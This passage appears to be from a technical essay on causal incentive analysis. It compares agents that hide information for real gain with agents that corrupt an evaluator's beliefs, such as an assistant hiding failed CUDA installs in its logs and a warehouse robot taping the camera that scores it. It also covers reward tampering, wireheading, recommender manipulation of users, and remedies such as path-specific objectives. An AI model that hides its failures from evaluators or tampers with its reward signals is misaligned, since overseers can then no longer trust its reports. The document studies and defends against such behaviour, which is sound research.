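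Overjustification can occur when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, and when a log mentions only the drivers, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failed installation. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, but she values it at −4.4. Trying the installation with errors visible is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly, so training favours trying. The assistant then attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. As in belief corruption, the evaluator's estimate rises and the real payoff falls, but here her belief becomes more accurate.

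Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm a correct model of what the evaluator can't see. This produced the best policy in three of four test settings, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, which is shown in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the algorithm can't learn from the feedback how much the evaluator values each kind of success. It may therefore assign too much value to successes with error messages off.

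### One observation, two destinations

*The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley dissertation, treats observation interference and these failures of human feedback within a single framework. We can likewise draw them in one notation. Let A be the assistant's action, O what the person sees, D a decision she makes afterwards, B her belief about what the assistant achieved, R the real payoff and E her estimate of it. The two paths are

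$$A \to O \to D \to R \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \to O \to B \to E.$$

The assistant that filters the list has R as its utility node and uses the first path, while the assistant that hides errors has E as its utility node and uses the second. Both have an instrumental control incentive on O, and both incentives are for direct control because neither path passes through a later decision by the assistant. If we treated the person and the list-filtering assistant as a single decision-maker, D would be one of its own decisions and the incentive would be for information. This regrouping doesn't change the second path, because it contains no decision after A.

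In the example from Lang and colleagues, the person only evaluates the log, so hiding an error can't improve the outcome through her later actions. *RLHS* (2025) points out that this setup leaves out the decisions people make after the interaction. If she went on to run an experiment that needed CUDA, hiding a failure in the log would raise E through her belief and lower R through her decision to run it.

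The two assistants also differ in what happens when the person learns their policy. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she still picks from the filtered list and earns 1. But an evaluator who knows that the other assistant always hides failures values a log that mentions only the drivers at −5. The evaluator's estimate for hiding errors is then 3, which equals the real payoff and is lower than the 3.5 for showing them. An ideal reasoner who knows the policy exactly estimates the real payoff correctly under every policy, although Lang and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic.

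## What the tests separate across the cases, and what they cannot

The instrumental control test gives "yes" both for the assistant that filters a list, which raises the real payoff, and for the one that hides errors, which lowers it. The table extends this comparison to the main cases. The four middle columns show whether the graph admits each incentive on the observation or belief, and the last two show the payoffs before and after the agent changes that observation or belief. A dash means the test does not apply because the agent makes no decision of its own after the observation.

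| Observation or belief, and the change | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Real payoff | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count, firmware upgraded | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.8 → 0.95 | 0.8 → 0.95 |
| Shared camera, fake diamonds added (20 steps) | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 → 0 | 18 → 32 |
| Scoring software's own camera, taped | yes | no | yes | yes | 7 → 7 | 7 → 10 |
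| Belief about the diamond, lens taped (reward for 50 per cent confidence) | – | – | yes | yes | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Answer about the goal, biased source asked | yes | yes | yes | yes | 7 → 5 | 7 → 10 |
| Language model's grade for its own summary, used as reward | – | – | yes | yes | 0.20 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.95 |
| View of the rival's factory, boarded up | yes | yes | yes | yes | 9 → 16 | 9 → 16 |
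| Contents of the transparent box, evidential agent covers its eyes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1,000 → 1,000,000 | 1,000 → 1,000,000 |
| Cost of the treat, today's self does not look | – | – | yes | yes | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |
| Belief about Huntington's disease, test refused | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 → 0.05, or 1 → 1.05 if comfort counts | 0.5 → 1 |
| List of CUDA versions, incompatible ones removed | – | – | yes | yes | 0.25 → 1 | 0.25 → 1 |
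| Installation log, errors hidden | – | – | yes | yes | 3.5 → 3 | 3.5 → 4.5 |

The estimated utility rises in all twelve rows. The real payoff rises in five, stays the same in two and falls in four, and for Huntington's disease the change depends on whether comfort counts toward the payoff. The tests for value of control and for an instrumental control incentive give "yes" in every row. The results of the other two tests depend only on whether the agent acts again and can see the node when it does. None of the four tests would help an onlooker predict the real payoff.

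### Two problems with one graph

Attaching numbers to the graph doesn't solve this. The three-node graph $W \to X \to U$ can represent two different problems. In the first, W is the firm's decision whether to board up its window, X is the rival's output and U is the firm's profit. To keep to three nodes, we assume the profit depends only on the rival's output. It is 16 if the rival produces 4, and 9 if the rival produces 6. In the second, a robot has to clean a floor. W is its decision whether to cover its dirt sensor, X is the sensor's reading and U is the robot's reward, which is 16 for "clean" and 9 for "dirty". The floor is dirty, and a covered sensor always reads "clean".

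Covering up is optimal in both models and earns 16. If X alone took the value it would have had without the cover, utility would be 9 in both. Every other quantity we could compute would match too, because the two models have the same arrows, functions and probabilities, and the names of the nodes don't affect the calculation. No test on these three nodes can therefore tell the cases apart, even though the firm has earned 7 more and the robot's floor is as dirty as before.

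The missing fact is what U stands for. The firm wants profit itself, while the robot's reward only measures how clean the floor is, and we have to be told this. The blog post *wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* describes two cases in which even the software is the same. In both, an AI gets its reward when a human tester presses a button, and it tricks the tester into pressing it. If the developers wanted an honest verdict on the AI, this is wireheading. If the tester is a meddlesome inspector they wanted to satisfy and send away, the AI has done what they wanted. The post suggests that attempts to limit an AI's impact, or to keep it open to correction, probably also depend on at least a partial account of what people value.

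Everitt and colleagues (2019) face the same difficulty when they judge discrimination. In their example, two universities consider an applicant's choice of department, which is related to gender. One only wants to fit the right number of students into each department, so gender has no value of information for it. The other may be using the choice to infer gender. An outsider who doesn't know the universities' goals can't tell them apart. The developers of a machine-learning system have more information because they know the objective they train it on, but the trained system may not have adopted that objective as its goal.

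*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, meaning that it identifies what the agent has an incentive to do, given a causal graph. The graph and the meaning of its utility node have to come from outside the analysis.

### What a preference for blindness rules out

The diagrams do support the conclusion that an agent can't gain by blinding itself to an observation, even if doing so carries no penalty, when the observation affects utility only through the agent's own later decisions. This assumes that the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, that its preferences don't change and that it always chooses optimally.

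The reason is the same as for the faulty tracker display. An agent that sees clearly could replace its observation with what the blinded agent would have seen, and then act as that agent would. If several decisions follow, it has to remember the replacement so that it can use the same one each time. It also needs stable preferences, because a later self with other aims might not carry out the plan.

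Everitt and colleagues state the graphical part of this more generally in the reward-tampering paper. If every path from an observation to utility passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only instrumental goal for the observation is to make it more informative about something else. The agent may still want to swap one kind of evidence for another, as with the two trackers that couldn't be ranked.

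If an agent gives something up to blind itself, at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false. Without that sacrifice the inference fails, because an agent with no use for its camera might cover it for no reason. The cases contain five ways an agent can benefit from blinding itself, and each suggests an experiment.

| What carries the gain | Case | A change that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
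| A reward computed from the reading | Fake diamonds on the lens | Compute the reward from another camera |
| Another decision-maker | The boarded-up window | Hide the boards from the rival |
| A predictor | The transparent box | Let a coin decide whether to fill the box |
| A later self | The treat | Settle tomorrow's choice today |
| Utility that depends on belief | The test for Huntington's disease | None for a person; for a machine, reward the state of the world |

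If the agent stops blinding itself after one of these changes, the corresponding route was at least part of the reason. The first route requires a reward signal. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares a reinforcement learner in a delusion box to a rat that presses a bar to stimulate its own brain's reward centre, and notes that agents without reward signals have no counterpart this precise.

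The argument assumes that the agent judges its acts by their causal effects. The evidential prisoner does not, so he pays for a red light even though he gains in none of these ways. The argument also assumes that the agent is competent. A badly trained agent may cover its lens because it never learned what the picture was for.

The route alone doesn't show which of the two behaviours we are looking at. The rival in the duopoly and the evaluator who reads the installation log both react to what someone has hidden. The rival's reaction earns the firm real money, while the evaluator's only inflates her estimate.

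### Real payoff and estimate as separate nodes

A graph with one utility node has no place for this difference, so we can draw two: the real payoff R and the estimated utility E. We also add a node S for the state of the agent's source of information, which is either clear or covered. Let d be the decision to cover it. Starting from an agent that leaves the source alone, we ask how R and E would change if S alone behaved as though the agent had chosen d:

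$$\Delta_R = \mathbb{E}[R_{S_d}] - \mathbb{E}[R], \qquad \Delta_E = \mathbb{E}[E_{S_d}] - \mathbb{E}[E].$$

If both are positive, the case looks like strategic ignorance. If only $\Delta_E$ is positive, it looks like belief corruption. This comparison is an inference from the cases, not an established criterion, but it builds on existing work. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues note that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect that passes through one variable. They test whether that effect on a single utility differs from zero, while we use the sign of the effect on each of two outcomes.

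For the firm, S is the window, which affects profit by determining both what the firm sees and how much the rival produces. If only the firm's view changed, the rival would still produce 6, the blind firm would produce 4 and the profit would be 8 instead of 9. If only the rival's output changed, both firms would produce 4 and the profit would be 16. The firm's accounts are accurate, so R and E change together.

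For the second warehouse robot, S is the lens. If only the scoring software were blinded, the robot's score would rise from 7 to 10, as it does when the software has its own camera. If only the robot's driving were blinded, it would deliver 8 parcels and have 5 collisions, and the software would count every collision.

| What the cover changes | Change in real payoff | Change in estimated utility |
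|---|---|---|
| Firm: its own view only | −1 | −1 |
| Firm: the rival's output only | +7 | +7 |
| Firm: both | +7 | +7 |
| Robot: the score only | 0 | +3 |
| Robot: its driving only | −4 | −4 |
| Robot: both | −4 | +1 |

The separate effects don't add up to the combined one because they interact. The robot's blind driving lowers its score less when nobody counts the extra collisions. R and E differ only where the lens affects the score without affecting what happens in the warehouse.

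We need S, not just the picture or the view, because the firm's gain doesn't pass through its view. We need to restrict the comparison to S because covering a lens may have other effects. Suppose the tape also holds a loose cable in place, which is worth 5 more parcels to the second robot. Its real payoff then rises from 7 to 8 and its score from 7 to 13. Comparing these totals would suggest strategic ignorance, but the robot would do even better with the cable fixed and the lens clear.

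For Newcomb's problem, we also have to change the evidential agent's decision rule in a mechanised graph, because not looking benefits the agent only through that rule. Both R and E then rise by 999,000 dollars.

### Taking a path out of the objective

The comparison is a diagnosis, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the same kind of effect as a remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, as with a person's political beliefs. They train the agent to maximise only the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through the delicate part, rather than looking for a better reward. They score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

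In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent would have to push them into the river first. An ordinary agent pushes them. If the agent must evaluate every plan as though the person were still on the path, the short way appears to earn nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It still responds to the person's position but has no reason to change it.

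We can apply a path-specific objective to the second warehouse robot by scoring each action as though the scoring software's lens had stayed clear. Taping then earns 3 and leaving the lens alone earns 7, so the robot leaves it alone. We can do the same to the firm by treating the rival's output as delicate and holding it at 6. Boarding up the window then appears to earn 8 and leaving it open 9, so the firm leaves it open and earns 9, although boarding it up would have earned 16. A path-specific objective removes whichever path the designer names, whether that path carries real gains or an inflated estimate. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate a complicated ethical decision.

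The framework covers several remedies for reward tampering as special cases. Counterfactual rewards use a trusted policy to determine what would have happened by default. Evaluating the future with the current reward function amounts to holding the delicate part fixed as it is now. A designer can also use a rule for how that part normally changes.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions. The problem arises when one node carries influence along both the path we keep and the path we cut. To measure the effect of the robot's blind driving alone, we would need the shared picture to be dark for the robot and clear for the software. In the warehouse, we could do this by installing a second camera. When the node is a person's opinion, we can't make it both changed and unchanged, so the designer has to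 rely on a simulation.

### Which effect the agent intended

Farquhar and colleagues say their agent does not *intend* to affect the delicate part. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention exactly. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to lead to the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intends to collect the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire even if the car were sure to burn anyway.

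In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows and $\hat\pi$ an alternative. The outcomes Y are intended if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the condition. The right side is the value of the alternative when Y turns out as it would have under π. The full definition also limits the guarantee to particular settings of the noise, so that lucky accidents don't count as intended.

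This gives a finer answer for the duopoly than the incentive tests do. Boarding up the window earns 16. If the rival were sure to produce 4 anyway, leaving the window open would also earn 16, so the firm intends to lower the rival's output. If the firm were sure to see nothing anyway, leaving the window open would earn only 8, so the firm doesn't intend its own ignorance, which is a side effect of the boards. The agent that earns full reward for being 50 per cent confident does intend to stay ignorant, because a clear lens would be as good as a taped one if its confidence were sure to stay at 50 per cent.

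The instrumental control test gives "yes" for both the firm's view and the rival's output. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through the node to utility. So the distinction between the view and the rival's output appears only in the numbers.

The test also has a behavioural version, which doesn't require us to know the agent's utility. We guarantee an outcome in the real environment and see whether the agent changes what it does. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin right in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

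This version could supply the fact that the three-node graph lacked. Suppose the boards cost the firm 1, and an accountant secretly offers to record a profit of 16 whatever happens. A firm that wants the recorded figure no longer needs the boards, but one that wants the money still puts them up because it earns 15 with them and 9 without. Similarly, we could hold the cleaning robot's reward constant and see whether it uncovers its sensor.

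The two versions of intention agree if the agent adapts optimally to every intervention and switches policy only for a strict gain. Real systems may not meet those conditions, and an intervention may change more than the outcome we meant to fix. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. The extra sentence probably made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or weigh harmlessness more heavily. This is more likely than the naive interpretation of the test, that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Similarly, a robot that learns its reward is fixed might conclude that somebody is testing it.

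### Mixed motives, missing arrows and hidden payoffs

An agent may gain from covering its lens in both ways at once. Suppose a third warehouse has both a rival that slows down for taped robots and software that uses the robot's own camera to count collisions. Tape lets the robot deliver 3 more parcels and hides 3 collisions that would happen anyway, with a penalty of 1 for putting it on. The tape's effect through the lens raises R by 3 and E by 6. Both changes are positive, so comparing their signs suggests strategic ignorance, although half of the rise in E is false.

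The difference $\Delta_E - \Delta_R$ is more informative than the signs. It is 3 for this robot, 0 for the firm and 5 for the second robot, which matches the number of collisions the scoring software misses. The difference is meaningful only if R and E are in the same units, and in the gridworld, diamonds delivered and observed reward are not.

Mixed motives also complicate the behavioural test. This robot would still gain 2 by hiding its collisions if the rival were sure to slow down, or 2 from the extra parcels if the collisions were sure to go uncounted. It leaves its lens clear only if we guarantee both outcomes. Ward and colleagues allow for this by defining intention for sets of outcomes. Their example is Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, when no single reason would be enough. An experimenter who guarantees one outcome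 at a time would miss all three reasons.

If the diagram is wrong, the exclusion argument can lead to a false accusation. An analyst who doesn't know about the rival in the first warehouse would see the robot give something up to cover its lens, find no honest reason for this in the diagram, and conclude that the robot is cheating its scoring system. An analyst who wrongly believes that the second robot's score comes from ceiling cameras might look for a rival that doesn't exist. Everitt and colleagues accept that one has to know the causal relationships, although for artificial agents these often follow from the design. They also say that diagrams struggle with relationships that change over time. The rival's reaction to tape is an example, because it would stop if the operators found a second lens behind the tape.

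The agent's own diagram may be wrong too. Ward and colleagues discuss a familiar case from philosophy in which Louis is driving to kill his uncle when nerves make him lose control of the car, and he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his model of the world the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. Similarly, a robot that doesn't know its score comes from its own camera might cover the lens to keep out dust. Its score would rise and its real payoff would fall, but it would not have intended the higher score.

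The comparison also depends on how well we know the real payoff. In the warehouses, ceiling cameras can measure it. For the person who refuses the Huntington's test, $\Delta_E$ is 0.5, but $\Delta_R$ is −0.45 if only the outcome counts and +0.05 if comfort counts as well. We couldn't decide which to use by collecting more data about the disease. Farquhar and colleagues had such cases in mind, and their objective doesn't require us to rank the delicate states. It can therefore remove an incentive to influence someone's beliefs when nobody can say which beliefs would be better, but for the same reason we can't use it to judge whether the influence would have been good or bad.

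### Influence without an incentive

All of these methods test for effects that serve the agent's goal. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, object that an agent may influence a variable in a harmful way without having an incentive to do so. They criticize a design by Carey and colleagues for a system that recommends posts by predicting what users would click on if their opinions had not changed. Changed opinions then have no path to the system's utility, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

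A comment on the post gives an example in which the design works. A system built to maximise clicks suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and stops when the user doesn't click. Users have a 50 per cent chance of clicking on each cat post and a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a first panda post, but anyone who clicks on the first panda post becomes fond of pandas and clicks on all the rest. Panda posts earn 2 clicks on average and cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary system shows pandas. The redesigned system leaves the change in taste out of its calculation. Its estimate for panda posts is therefore about 0.66 clicks, and it shows cats.

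In Armstrong and Gorman's example, a game matches new players with stronger opponents to make them buy expensive items. A player who loses to someone with a flashy mace comes to overrate maces, and also starts to learn how to use one. The redesigned system has to predict what the player would buy if their skill had changed but their ranking of weapons had not. It never observes that case, because the two always change together. Its data therefore fit both a model that attributes the purchase to the ranking and one that attributes it to the skill. If the system learns the skill model, it predicts that the player would buy the mace even with the old ranking, so it keeps choosing the same opponents.

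One of the criticised paper's authors agreed in a reply that an agent with no control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect. They had renamed the "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was more serious than a side effect, because the system may learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the player.

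Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They tested the method in a simulated recommendation service in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and they didn't meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random.

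The objection also applies to the second warehouse robot. Its path-specific objective requires a prediction of how many collisions a clear lens would have recorded while the robot drove blind, and the right answer is 5. But in the software's data, blind driving always occurs with a dark picture, which records zero collisions. A model learned from this data could therefore predict that blind driving causes no collisions. It would then score taping at 8 and a clear lens at 7, and the robot would keep taping. Records from the ceiling cameras would correct the model, because they show the collisions whether or not the lens is taped.
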